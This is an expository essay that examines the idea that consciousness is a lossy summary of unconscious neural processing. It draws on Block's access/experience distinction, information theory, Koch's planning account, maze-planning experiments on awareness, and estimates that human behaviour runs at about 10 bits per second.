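# Consciousness as a lossy summary of unconscious neural processing: the functional explanation and the evidence

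## What does it mean to call consciousness a lossy summary?

Many neuroscientists and psychologists hold that the brain does most of its work unconsciously, and that a person is aware of only a summary of the results. "Lossy" is an engineering term meaning that the original can't be fully recovered from the summary. The weakest version of this idea describes what gets into awareness, while the strongest is a theory of what consciousness is.

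Two friends talking as they walk across a park have to coordinate their muscles, adjust to each dip in the path and stay upright. Afterwards they could report that the grass was wet, but not how they did any of this. Clark (2015), in *Automaticity of walking*, reviewed how the nervous system controls walking. Circuits in the spinal cord, brainstem and cerebellum control much of steady walking, and electrical stimulation of the lower spinal cord produces walking-like leg movements even in people with complete spinal cord injuries. When the slope of the ground changes unexpectedly, spinal reflexes can adjust the step much faster than the cerebrum could. The prefrontal cortex, which handles planning and deliberate control, is about equally active at slow and moderate steady speeds. It becomes more active when people set off, change speed or do another task as they walk, so the friends' walking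 still demands some attention. These studies measured demands on attention, which is not quite the same as awareness, so an argument about consciousness has to distinguish the two.

The philosopher Block (1995) distinguished two meanings of "conscious" in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. *Phenomenal consciousness* is experience itself, such as what it is like to taste coffee or have a headache, whether or not the person can report it. *Conscious access* to a content means being able to report it, reason with it and use it to control action deliberately. Access is defined by what information does in a system, so scientists can test for it by observing what the system does. Block thought that nobody could define phenomenal consciousness without circularity, and that the best anyone could do was point to examples.

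In one of those examples, a person deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside the window for some time. On Block's reading, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. A sceptic can answer that the experience also began at noon and that memory supplied the rest. In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues treat experience and access as two conditions that every conscious state must meet, rather than as separate types of consciousness. On their account, if the person truly had no access to the noise before noon, the brain was processing it unconsciously.

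*Unconscious processing* is neural processing of information of which the person is not aware, though it may affect behaviour. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), a paper by 32 researchers, proposed a working test for experiments. Processing counts as unconscious if some feature of a stimulus affects perception, thought or brain activity and the person cannot report having perceived it. This excludes cases where someone plainly sees a thing but doesn't notice its influence. Because the test relies on report, it is a test of access, and the paper took no side on whether people experience more than they can access, a possibility known as overflow. Phillips, in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, welcomed the recommendations but argued that the disagreements would survive them because they are about theory. In the drill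 example, even a careful test of whether the person could report the noise at five to twelve would not settle whether Block or Mudrik is right about the experience.

A *functional explanation* accounts for a state by what it does in a larger system. Pumping is a function of the heart because it helps to explain how the body circulates oxygen. The heart also makes a thudding sound, but as Seth (2008) points out in *Functions of Consciousness*, the sound doesn't help to explain circulation. Biologists sometimes use "function" in a stronger sense, to mean the effect that explains why an organism has the trait at all. Shepherd and Bayne distinguish the two senses in *How to think about the functions of consciousness*. Human brains can read, for example, but nobody thinks they evolved for reading. Someone can ask what consciousness does, in either sense, without accepting functionalism, the philosophical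 view that a mental state simply consists in its causal role.

### What a lossy summary loses

A compression is lossy when it turns several different originals into the same shortened version, so nobody can tell from that version alone which original it came from. Information theory measures the loss in bits, where one bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

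If a line can lie at any of 256 evenly spaced, equally likely orientations, eight well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify its orientation, since 2⁸ = 256. The orientation therefore carries 8 bits of information. Suppose a person who sees the line reports only whether it is upright, flat, leaning left or leaning right. Each category covers 64 orientations, so the report carries 2 bits, and a listener would need six more questions to find the exact orientation. In *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023) measure this loss as H(X|Y), the uncertainty that remains about an input X once the output Y is known. It equals H(X), the original uncertainty about X, minus I(X;Y), the information that X and Y share. For the line, the loss is 8 − 2 = 6 bits.

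Whether those 6 bits matter depends on what the person has to do. Losing them doesn't affect performance if the task is to press one of four buttons, one for each category. But the same loss causes errors if the person has to post a letter through a slot tilted at the same angle. The best guess from "leaning left" is the middle of a band 45 degrees wide, which will be wrong by about 11 degrees on average and by as much as 22.

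Rate–distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, makes this trade-off exact. For any average error that a system can tolerate, it defines the minimum amount of information that the system's descriptions must carry. The more error the system tolerates, the shorter its descriptions can be. Errors are weighted by their consequences, so a good short description drops the distinctions that matter least. Marzen and DeDeo (2015), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, give the example of an animal that can safely use one representation for both tigers and lions but had better not mistake a tiger for a bush. Mistaking a bush for a tiger is less harmful, and their mathematics allows for the asymmetry. In their simulations, an organism could reduce an environment of hundreds of distinct states to a few dozen representations and lose about 1% in fitness.

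Their argument applies equally to a cell that needs to tell heat from acidity. Lossy compression is common throughout biology, and most of it presumably involves no awareness, so compression alone cannot distinguish conscious from unconscious processing.

Some theorists doubt that consciousness is lossy. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2014) argue in *Is Consciousness Computable?* that a mind that integrated new information lossily would continually damage its existing memories, and that it is more natural to model consciousness as lossless integration. They then prove that complete lossless integration requires functions that no computer can compute. Their premise is weak, at least as an objection to the lossy-summary idea, which concerns detail that the mind never takes in. A mind can miss most of the detail in front of it without damaging the memories it already has.

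### Four operations behind one word

When a driver glances across a car park of forty cars, "summary" could refer to at least four things that happen next, and each discards something different.

Selection can preserve one item in full while losing the rest, as when the driver reads one number plate and takes in nothing of the others. Attention works partly in this way. In dichotic listening experiments, which Block describes, people hear a different programme in each ear and attend to one of them. They can report only superficial features of the other programme, yet it influences how they interpret ambiguous sentences in the one they are following. The brain therefore still processes unselected material that the listener cannot report.

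Or the driver may think "blue hatchback", which re-encodes a complicated sight in two words. Ji and colleagues offer a mechanism for this. Networks of neurons often have a few stable patterns of activity, called attractors, and many starting states drift into the same one. A word can then label the pattern without describing it, much as a name brings back a face. They cite recordings from the auditory cortex of mice, where small groups of neurons had between one and three response patterns, with abrupt jumps between them. A simple classifier identified the sound 86.2% of the time when it knew only which patterns had occurred, and 87.3% of the time when it had the full activity, so the patterns kept nearly all the information useful for the task. Re-encoding can also lose nothing. "Forty identical white vans" is short and, if the vans really are identical, fully describes their appearance.

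Looking at the whole car park, the driver may get the impression that the cars are mostly dark and fairly large. Psychologists call such properties ensemble statistics. They describe the group, and people can perceive them without any record of the individual members. Even here, "summary" can mean different things. *Demystifying visual awareness* distinguishes the average size of a set of items from summary image statistics, which are a large number of measurements that the visual system may compute over the whole field of view, whatever it contains. A large set of these statistics might retain a good deal of the scene, whereas a handful of averages would lose most of it.

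Finally, there is a dim shape at the far end that could be a person or a post, and the driver sees a person. This operation is settling, in which a single interpretation replaces an uncertain estimate and the odds are lost. The Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as a cube in either of two orientations, works the same way. Viewers see one orientation, then abruptly the other, and never a mixture. All the lines remain in view throughout, so settling can discard the uncertainty without losing any detail. *The function of conscious vision* places conscious vision at about this point, as the end result once the visual system has resolved the possible ambiguities. It also notes that when a mask (a second image shown close in time) cuts the process short, many features have still registered and can still influence behaviour.

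An experiment that demonstrates one of these operations is poor evidence for the others. For example, proof that attention selects an item wouldn't show whether the item arrives in full detail, and proof that people see one cube at a time doesn't show how many cars they see.

### Three claims and what would test them

The *content claim* is that we are aware of a reduced version of what the brain processes. The *purpose claim* is that this reduction serves a function, such as making planning feasible. The *identity claim* is that being conscious of something consists in having such a summary in the right functional role. People easily move from one claim to the next, but each requires a different kind of evidence.

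Researchers can test the content claim by comparing what people can report with what their behaviour or brain activity reveals. In *Dissociating implicit and explicit ensemble representations reveals the limits of visual perception* (Hansmann-Roth, Kristjánsson and colleagues, 2021), 18 observers searched several times in a row for an oddly coloured diamond among many others, whose colours always came from the same bell-shaped distribution. When the observers then had to choose which of two new sets looked more like the earlier ones, they could use differences in average colour and in spread, but they could not tell a bell-shaped set from one with its colours spread evenly. Yet their search times followed the bell curve. They took longest to find a new target when its colour lay near the middle of the old distribution, and they became gradually faster as the colour moved away.

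The content claim predicts this pattern, but there are two reservations. First, the choice task may have been less sensitive, since observers had to remember the earlier sets and compare them with new ones. Second, the phrase "summary of unconscious processing" suggests that the brain shortens the rich representation to get the reportable one. Observers who judged the average precisely also judged the spread precisely, but neither kind of precision correlated with precision in the search task. Hansmann-Roth and colleagues conclude that the two tasks probably draw on different representations. If so, the brain may not have derived the coarse, reportable version from the detailed one.

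Even if the content claim is true, the reduction might be a useless side effect of limited wiring, as the thud of a heartbeat is a side effect of pumping blood. To support the purpose claim, researchers would have to show that a system plans or chooses better with the short version than with the long one, or that people lose some ability when information fails to reach awareness. Shepherd and Bayne warn against looking only for abilities that are impossible without consciousness, because consciousness might improve an ability that can exist without it, or even interfere with it. Seth similarly argues that even if a creature could in principle do a task without consciousness, consciousness may still play a role when a human does it.

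A function attributed to consciousness may belong to access to information rather than to experience. People with blindsight, who have damage to the primary visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet guess correctly about some of what is there. They do not use this information spontaneously, and several writers concluded that the function of experience must be to make information usable. Block calls this inference a fallacy because the patients lack access as well as experience, and making information usable is what access is. An experiment that compares seen with unseen stimuli can therefore support a function for access while leaving open whether experience contributes anything.

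The purpose claim can likewise be true while the identity claim is false. Block imagines a "super-blindsighter" whose knowledge of what is in the blind field comes to mind unprompted, as the solution to a problem sometimes does. This person knows there is an X on the left and can use that knowledge to reason and act, but says there is nothing it is like to see it. The summary would serve its purpose without any visual experience. Functionalists can reply, as Block anticipates, that the super-blindsighter's access is poorer than that of ordinary sight, so the case does not separate experience from full, high-quality access. Real blindsight patients do not help settle the matter, because they generally need an experimenter to prompt their guesses.

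The most direct version of the identity claim comes from *Compressionism* (Maguire, Mulhall and colleagues, 2015), which proposes that data compression is the specific mechanism supporting both intelligence and consciousness. Taken alone, that proposal would seem to count the cell that tells heat from acidity as conscious, along with programs that compress photographs. The identity claim therefore needs its clause about the right functional role, and much of the scientific disagreement is over what that role is. One prominent candidate is a global workspace, a limited-capacity system that makes selected information available across the brain.

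Some versions of the identity claim can be tested fairly simply. If a representation is the basis of an experience, the two should match in content. *An embarrassment of richnesses* (2024) uses this principle to argue against the idea that ensemble representations make up our experience of the edges of the visual field. If our experience of a group of differently sized circles, seen out of the corner of the eye, consisted in a representation of their average size, every circle should look average-sized, which is hard to reconcile with how a mixed group looks. This is a strong objection to averages, but it does not apply to a version based on selection, in which the summary keeps the size of the one circle that the person attends to.

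Passing the matching test would show only that the summary and the experience go together. Anyone who thinks we must also explain why having the summary should feel like anything will want more. Signorelli, Szczotka and Prentner (2021), in *Explanatory profiles of models of consciousness*, compared 14 influential models and found that their proponents disagree about what would count as a satisfactory explanation, and sometimes about which phenomenon they are trying to explain.

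## Why would a brain need a conscious summary?

People are usually aware of their conclusions but hardly ever of how they reached them. When someone tries to recall a primary school teacher's name, it comes to mind or it doesn't, and they have no sense of what the brain did to find it. Two American psychologists turned this observation into a general rule in the mid-twentieth century. Karl Lashley wrote that "No activity of mind is ever conscious", and noted that we don't experience how the brain builds a perception or produces a sentence. George Miller repeated the rule and added that we are conscious of the result of thinking, not the process. Earl (2014) quotes both in *The biological function of consciousness* and lists many later writers who agreed. The neuroscientists Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi, for example, compared mental addition to passing a request to the brain, which then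 delivers the answer.

The rule supports the content claim, at least for thinking, but it doesn't explain why a brain would make the results conscious, or show that conscious results have no effect. Someone who multiplies 47 by 6 in their head may be aware of 240, then 42, then 282, and of nothing in between. The last step still depends on the 240 and the 42. So a conscious result may matter because a later unconscious process uses it.

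### One interpretation, held for the planners

In *Are we aware of neural activity in primary visual cortex?*, Crick and Koch (1995) argued that primates are not directly aware of activity in the primary visual cortex (V1), the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex. They based this on the anatomy of macaque monkeys and on an idea about the function of visual awareness. Kanai, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness*, summarise the idea as follows: awareness produces the best interpretation of the current scene and makes it available for voluntary action after a delay.

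The brain has to interpret what the eyes send it, because a patch of light on the retina could come from a small object nearby or a large one far away. In a magazine article, Crick and Koch called vision an "ill posed" problem, meaning that the incoming data don't determine a single answer and the brain must use past experience to reach one. The brain also has to keep this interpretation while it plans, because the object may be out of view before the plan is ready.

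If awareness serves planning, the neurons responsible for it should have direct access to the planning areas in the frontal lobes. In the monkey, no neuron in V1 sends its output directly to the front of the brain. Crick and Koch therefore concluded that activity in V1 is not enough for visual awareness, though an intact V1 may still be necessary for normal sight, as the eyes are.

Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, objected that Crick and Koch's argument is trivial on one meaning of "conscious" and unsupported on the other. If "conscious" means available for direct control, then an area with no direct connection to the controlling areas isn't conscious by definition. Block compares this to learning that a drug causes sleep and then announcing that it is a sleeping pill. If Crick and Koch meant phenomenal consciousness, they needed a reason why the connection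 must be direct, since activity in V1 might contribute to experience but influence planning only through other areas. They had cited the retina, which controls behaviour indirectly and isn't conscious. Block replied that the retina has neither access nor experience, so it isn't evidence about an area that might have one without the other.

Block's objection to the argument about V1 seems right. It weakens the proposal about function much less if we read that proposal as a claim about access, namely that a brain that plans would benefit from settling on an interpretation and keeping it where the planning areas can use it. Kanai and colleagues defend roughly this version of the proposal, and note that one of its two originators may since have changed position on V1.

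### Executive summaries and zombie agents

Koch later proposed that consciousness gives the planning stages of the brain an "executive summary" of the current state of the world, according to Martinez-Conde (2004) in *A Review of Christof Koch’s The Quest for Consciousness*. Koch told Ramsøy, in *Interview with Christof Koch*, that the summary also covers the body and goes to "a system that contemplates diverse courses of action". The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene similarly compares the conscious summary to a memo from an intelligence service.

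An executive reads the summary consciously, but Koch thinks the reader in the frontal lobes is probably unconscious. He and the linguist Ray Jackendoff hold that we aren't directly aware of our thoughts, only of the images, sounds, inner speech and bodily feelings that go with them. This agrees with Lashley and Miller. It also avoids a regress, because a reader that had to be conscious in order to read would seem to need a smaller reader inside it.

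*On the zombie within* (Koch and Crick, 2001) describes sensorimotor systems in the primate brain that work without consciousness, and asks, "Why aren't we just big bundles of unconscious zombie agents?" A zombie agent here is a fast, stereotyped routine that turns sensory input into movement, such as the one that shapes the hand as it reaches for a glass. (Philosophers use "zombie" to mean an imaginary being that acts exactly like a person but has no experience.) Koch and Crick tentatively answered that consciousness lets the system plan future actions, which opens up a potentially infinite range of behaviour.

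Koch argues in the closing chapter of the 2004 book, reprinted in the Caltech magazine Engineering & Science, that a simple animal can perhaps get by on zombie agents alone. A mammal has many senses and many ways of moving, and a separate agent for every combination of input and output would take up too much room in the skull. As an invented example, an animal that meets ten kinds of object in ten kinds of place with ten possible goals would need a thousand dedicated routines. A system that represents object, place and goal separately needs only thirty representations, plus some general way of working out what to do with them. Koch proposes that evolution produced such a system to plan and to deal with the unexpected, and that awareness is the compact form in which it receives its information.

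Koch also derived a test for consciousness. Zombie agents deal only with the present. One of them can shake an outstretched hand immediately, but not several seconds after seeing it. So if an animal can hold back an instinctive response and make a choice after a few seconds' delay, without much training, it must be using a planning system, and in humans at least that system is closely linked to consciousness. The test depends on that link. Kanai and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the test, acknowledge studies that report working memory, which holds information over short delays, without awareness.

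The argument from skull space gives good support for having a general-purpose planner, but much weaker support for the claim that the planner's input has to be experienced. When the imaginary interviewer in the chapter asks why planning should go with subjective feelings, Koch replies that there are many answers, none of them persuasive.

### Consciousness as input

Earl takes Lashley and Miller's rule further than Koch does, arguing that consciousness does no processing at all. Earl reasons that conscious brain structures didn't improve an animal's camouflage or digestion, so if they were useful, they must have changed its behaviour. Earl also argues, partly from introspection and partly from experiments on the timing of decisions, that consciousness doesn't choose or control actions. In the best-known of these experiments, by Benjamin Libet, people moved a finger whenever they liked and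 noted when they first felt the intention. Electrical activity on the scalp began building up about 350 milliseconds before the time they gave. Earl concedes that such experiments are never quite conclusive, because the moment of a decision is hard to determine. Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller, for instance, used a signal more specific to the movement and found that some decisions came before the signal, though on average they came after it.

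If consciousness affects behaviour but does no processing, it must supply information to something that does. Earl calls this the *flexible response mechanism*, which produces plans, decisions and other responses when automatic behaviour would work badly. It works by manipulating information, so its input has to be restricted to what matters for the task. Earl's evidence is that conscious contents seem to meet this requirement, and that the mechanism does worse when something is missing from them. People who lose their emotional feelings tend to decide badly. People with blindsight don't spontaneously respond to what is in their blind field. And a driver who means to stop at the shop on the way home will drive straight past unless the intention is in mind at the right moment.

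Consciousness could do no processing and still have a function, which is to hold information where another mechanism can read it. In the multiplication, the 240 did no adding, but the sum depended on it. The account is weaker on experience. Earl holds that an array of qualities such as colours and sounds carries the information and makes the input conscious. As with blindsight, the evidence from missing information supports a function for access but does not settle whether he is right about qualities.

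Kanai and colleagues think that a summary of the present isn't enough for planning. A person on the couch who considers going to the kitchen to make coffee has to represent a kitchen that is out of sight and an action that hasn't happened. They propose that the core function of consciousness is to generate such representations. Their analogy is a variational autoencoder, a neural network in which one half compresses an image into a short code and the other half expands the code into an image again. The second half can also produce new images without an input image. Kanai and colleagues locate consciousness in the expansion. If they are right, we are aware of something the brain rebuilds from the summary, rather than the summary itself. It would still be lossy, since it can't contain more information about the scene than the code did. Anything else in it comes from what the brain already knew.

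### How a shorter description makes planning feasible

*Model-based planning* means choosing an action by simulating its consequences in an internal model of the world. This can be slow because the number of possible paths multiplies with each step. A planner with 5 choices at each of 6 steps faces 5⁶ = 15,625 paths, while one with 2 choices at each step faces 2⁶ = 64. A brain that could simulate 100 paths a second would need more than two and a half minutes to check all 15,625 paths, but less than a second to check all 64.

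A planner can avoid checking everything by ignoring unpromising branches, looking only a few steps ahead or falling back on habit. These methods all shorten the search through a fixed description of the problem. A planner can also change the description itself. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a jet-lagged visitor to London who wants to get to Buckingham Palace. The visitor could not realistically consider every station on the underground map, but can plan with the few lines that matter.

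Mark Ho and colleagues turned this into a mathematical model, *value-guided construal*, in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022). A construal is a simplified representation that includes some items and leaves out the rest. The value of a construal *c* is

VOR(*c*) = U(π_c) − C(*c*)

where π_c is the plan that someone would make using only the items in *c*, U is how useful that plan is, and C is the cost of keeping those items in mind.

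Suppose that a maze has a long wall between the start and the goal and a small block in a far corner. A planner who ignores the wall runs into it and takes 16 moves, while one who allows for it takes 10. If the planner loses one point for each move and one for each obstacle held in mind, the score is −16 with neither obstacle in mind, −17 with only the block, −12 with both, and −11 with only the wall. The best summary therefore includes only the wall. Leaving out the block is harmless, as confusing lions with tigers was, because the lost detail wouldn't have changed what to do.

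With 7 obstacles, each included or left out, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible construals. The model gives more valuable construals a higher probability but does not always pick the best one. The predicted probability that an obstacle is represented is the sum of the probabilities of all the construals that include it.

The model is implausible as a description of what brains do, because it has to solve the maze 128 times, once for each construal, to find the best one. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues accept that people can't be doing this. They use the model as a standard for what an ideal summary would contain, and look to attention to explain how people approximate it. In another recent proposal, the "Just in Time" model, people build up the representation bit by bit as they simulate possible paths.

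### What people noticed in the mazes

Ho and colleagues had found that people's awareness of obstacles in a maze roughly follows the model. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues reanalysed two of those online experiments, with 161 and 162 participants, and ran a new one in the laboratory with 35. Participants moved a circle through an 11-by-11 grid from a start to a goal, around seven obstacles in the online mazes and six in the new ones. In one online experiment the obstacles stayed on the screen, and in the other, participants had to plan before they moved. In the laboratory they had six seconds to study the maze with their eyes fixed on the centre. The obstacles then disappeared, and a second later participants had to make their way through from memory. After each maze they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on a nine-point scale.

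The ratings seem to measure something real. Across separate groups of participants, people tended to remember the obstacles with high awareness ratings more accurately (a correlation of 0.86). When people had to move a cursor over hidden obstacles to reveal them, they tended to uncover the same ones (0.76).

People were more aware of the obstacles that the model counted as relevant, but their awareness also depended on where the obstacles were, which the model ignores. In the first online experiment, when someone rated their awareness of an obstacle's nearest neighbour one point higher, they rated the obstacle itself about a quarter of a point higher, with the other ratings held constant. The second-nearest neighbour had a similar effect, while higher ratings of the two furthest obstacles went with slightly lower ratings of the obstacle itself. The pattern remained after the researchers removed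 the model's own predictions from the ratings, and it appeared again in the other two experiments. Attention seems to work rather like a spotlight, in that attending to a relevant obstacle also makes people more aware of irrelevant ones beside it.

Participants who showed the strongest neighbour effect also had the sparsest ratings: they were very aware of some obstacles and hardly aware of others. Ratings matched the model better when most of the relevant obstacles were on one side of the maze, left or right, possibly because each half of the brain handles the opposite side of the visual field, which may make distractors on the other side easier to suppress. Three mazes were exceptions because people tended to attend to the wrong side. Whether the obstacles were above or below the centre had no consistent effect. Some people favoured one side even when it didn't help.

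The researchers then added the spotlight to the model by averaging each obstacle's prediction with the mean prediction for its neighbours within three squares. An obstacle with a relevance of 0.9 whose neighbours average 0.1 drops to 0.5, and a useless one among important neighbours rises. The new model fitted the ratings better in all three experiments, by 85, 203 and 71 points on the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing models. A difference of more than 10 usually counts as very strong evidence. In the laboratory experiment, though, the whole advantage came from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides. When they were on one side, the original model did better by 42 points. An ideal summary seems to describe what people notice fairly well when the layout makes it easy to attend to the right things, and less well otherwise.

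Participants solved mazes faster on trials where the model explained less of their awareness ratings. If the model's summaries are the best ones for planning, they should have been slower. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues call this surprising, and suggest that other influences, such as having the relevant obstacles on one side, affect both awareness and speed. That may be part of the explanation. The measure of departure from the model may also be too crude. It counts any difference, so someone who was clearly aware of the right obstacles and unaware of the rest could count as departing from the model's more graded predictions. Or the model may penalize extra obstacles too heavily, and people who noticed a few more than they needed may have felt safer and moved sooner.

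The task also left very little room for a good summary to improve performance. Participants solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds with no more than nine wasted moves, and the analysis of awareness kept only the successful trials. The data therefore can't show whether people fail more often when they notice the wrong things, which is the comparison most needed to test the claim about the summary's purpose.

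### Does planning need awareness?

da Silva Castanheira and colleagues argue that planning of this kind probably requires conscious representations. Early perceptual processing can carry many incompatible possibilities at once, such as a spread of probabilities over the orientations of a line, and most researchers think this stage is unconscious. Planning forward from all those possibilities would soon become unmanageable. Consciousness provides a much sharper representation of the current state, so it makes a better starting point. It is also worth waiting for a reliable estimate before committing to a long plan, and conscious representations combine information across the senses and over time. And a planner has to weigh facts against values, which consciousness is thought to help bring together. One of the team, Stephen Fleming, has a related argument with Matthias Michel that ties conscious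 vision to how far ahead an animal can see.

Settling on one interpretation reduces planning more when more things are in doubt. If a hiker can't tell whether a shape is a person or a post, a planner could plan for each, which would double the number of paths from 15,625 to 31,250 but still be manageable. Seven independent doubts of this kind would make 128 possible scenes and 2 million paths. The argument for a settled interpretation is therefore strongest for cluttered, uncertain scenes, and for plans in which every step brings further doubts.

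Settling on one interpretation also discards information the planner may need. Suppose the hiker comes to a frozen pond and the visual system estimates a 70% chance that the ice is thick. If the planner receives only "thick ice", the hiker will cross, but if it receives the odds, the hiker will walk round. People do often walk round, so some of the uncertainty must reach the planner, perhaps as a feeling of being unsure. Or the planner might work from two or three leading interpretations, or from a sample of them. The computational argument supports a short list of interpretations with some indication of confidence, and a single interpretation is the extreme case.

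This arithmetic applies whether or not the planner is conscious. A satellite navigation system plans over a network of junctions rather than a picture of the road, for the same reasons that apply to people, and nobody takes this as evidence that it is aware of the junctions. Showing that human planning needs a conscious representation, and not just a short one, requires evidence that the brain can use the short representation for planning only when the person is aware of it.

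The maze experiments don't show that awareness makes planning possible. They show that people tend to be aware of the obstacles they plan with, which could also happen if planning made people attend to those obstacles and awareness followed from the attention. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues mention this as one way the simplified representation could arise, as a "passive side-effect" of planning. People also gave their ratings after finishing the maze, and the ratings closely tracked memory, so they may partly reflect which obstacles a person had reason to remember.

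The experiments also don't match the argument, which is about settling ambiguity. The obstacles in the mazes were plain blue blocks with nothing ambiguous about them, so the mazes tested selection instead.

A more direct test would put an obstacle in the maze that participants can't report seeing, for instance by masking it, and check whether their routes still avoid it from several moves away. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest a similar version of the task with non-conscious cues. If routes avoided the hidden obstacle as reliably as a visible one, awareness would not be necessary for this kind of planning, even if the two usually occur together. If people ran into it, the result would be harder to interpret, because masking weakens the brain's signal as well as removing awareness, so the planning process might have had too little information.

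## How much information is lost between the senses and a decision?

A short description helps a planner only if the brain can reduce sensory input to that size. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, while human behaviour uses about 10.

### Timing a typist

An information rate depends on how many different things a person could do in the next second, and on how likely each of them is. Zheng and Meister's main example is an expert typist who copies a handwritten manuscript at 120 words a minute. With five characters to a word, that makes 10 keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters and the space bar were equally likely, each keystroke would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often finish a half-typed word, and on average each character carries only about 1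 bit. The typist's rate is therefore

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Meister explained in The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'* that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. That is about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The general formula is the one that gave the loss for the tilted line, rearranged:

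I = H(A) − H(A|C)

Here A is the person's next action, and C is the task and everything the person has done so far. An observer who has the manuscript can predict every keystroke of a perfect typist, so the second term is zero. Typing errors are unpredictable even with the manuscript, so they lower the rate.

The result depends on which actions count as different. A typist may hold a key down for 91 milliseconds or 92, but the letter is the same, so Zheng and Meister treat the difference as noise. Without a task, it is not obvious which differences to count, and they accept that an information rate for dancing or dreaming would be hard to define.

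They found rates of the same order in many other activities:

| Activity | How the rate arises | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | reaction time against the number of possible lamps | about 5 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | one of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
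| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | one of about 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 characters a second at 1 bit each | 28–45 |
| Recognising an object | about half a second each | 30–50 |

The cube is useful because the inspection comes before the solving, so slow fingers can't explain the low rate. The table also shows that "10 bits" is only an order of magnitude, and several of its figures are world records. According to The New York Times (2024), a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers found an average typing speed of 51 words a minute, which by the same calculation is about 4 bits a second.

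### From a billion bits to ten

Zheng and Meister estimate the input from the cones, the light-sensitive cells we use for daytime vision. One cone can transmit about 270 bits a second, and an eye has about 6 million cones, which gives 1.6 billion bits a second. They round this to a billion and divide it by 10 bits a second to get their ratio of 100 million to one.

Part of the gap comes from measuring the typist and the eye differently. The typist's rate leaves out everything predictable in the text, which cuts it to about a fifth of what the keyboard would allow. The eye's rate is the total capacity of all the cones, even though neighbouring cones usually receive much the same light and so send largely the same signal.

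The gap also shrinks if we measure further along the pathway. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. At 50 electrical pulses a second per fibre and 2 bits a pulse, they could carry at most about 100 million bits a second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a lower estimate of about 10 million, which researchers scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. Even on that estimate, the eye sends about a million bits for each one the typist uses.

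Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer" brain, which handles huge amounts of information from the senses and to the muscles through many parallel channels, from an "inner" brain, which combines a few selected bits with goals and memories to choose what to do. The retina's million output fibres work simultaneously, but chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time, and people at a noisy party can follow only one conversation.

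Zheng and Meister regard the slowness of the inner brain as unexplained. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person, and the prefrontal cortex has about a billion neurons. Selecting the relevant bits doesn't seem to need so many. AlexNet, an artificial neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, extracts 10 bits from an image of 1.2 million bits with only 650,000 units. They tentatively suggest that the brain needs the neurons to switch between selections. A driver who looks from the road to the mirror to the speedometer needs a different 10 bits each time, and the brain has to reroute its signals within a fraction of a second.

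### The older figure of 40 bits

Long before this estimate, popular accounts of the mind often stated that consciousness handles about 40 bits a second. One source is a table by the physiologist Manfred Zimmermann in the textbook *Human Physiology*. Xie and Alanwar report that it lists 10 million bits a second for vision, 1 million for touch, 100,000 each for hearing and smell, and 1,000 for taste, against a maximum of about 40 for conscious processing. The sensory figures total about 11 million, a number people still quote. The Danish science writer Tor Nørretranders made the comparison famous in his 1991 book, published in English as *The User Illusion*.

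In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 241*, Nørretranders puts conscious awareness at about 16 bits a second and traces the number to 1950s studies of how quickly people could make distinctions. The lamp experiments in the table above date from that decade. The psychologist William Hick asked people to press the key that matched whichever of two to ten lamps lit up. Their reaction times rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so each doubling, or extra bit, added about the same delay. If that delay is a fifth of a second, the rate is 5 bits a second.

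Such experiments measure how fast people can tell simple stimuli apart and respond, not how much they are aware of. The psychologist Køppe (1991) made this objection in *Bevidsthed*, in a review of Nørretranders's book, which had a table giving the eye 40 conscious bits a second and the sense of smell just 1. Køppe argued that 1 bit of smell can only mean that a person in a controlled experiment can tell whether two odours are the same. Køppe guessed that the 40 for vision came from flicker, since a light that pulses about 40 times a second starts to look steady, but the argument doesn't depend on that guess. Smelling a bakery involves recognising bread, and perhaps remembering a particular kitchen, neither of which a same-or-different test would measure.

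### What the rate leaves out

The most common objection to the 10-bit figure is that it omits most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that if Zheng and Meister had included the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble, they would have found "a vastly higher bit rate". Sauerbrei and J. Andrew Pruszynski developed the point in a published comment. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, they argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate cognition but not for the unconscious control of movement, which carries most of a person's information.

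The brain-implant company Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in the question, puts the information in basic posture alone at roughly 465 bits a second. It considers 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, sampled 10 times a second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10). This calculation overstates the information in posture at that resolution, because it assumes that each joint moves independently of the others and of where it was a tenth of a second earlier, which isn't true of a real body. Finer measurements of the joints would raise the total, though.

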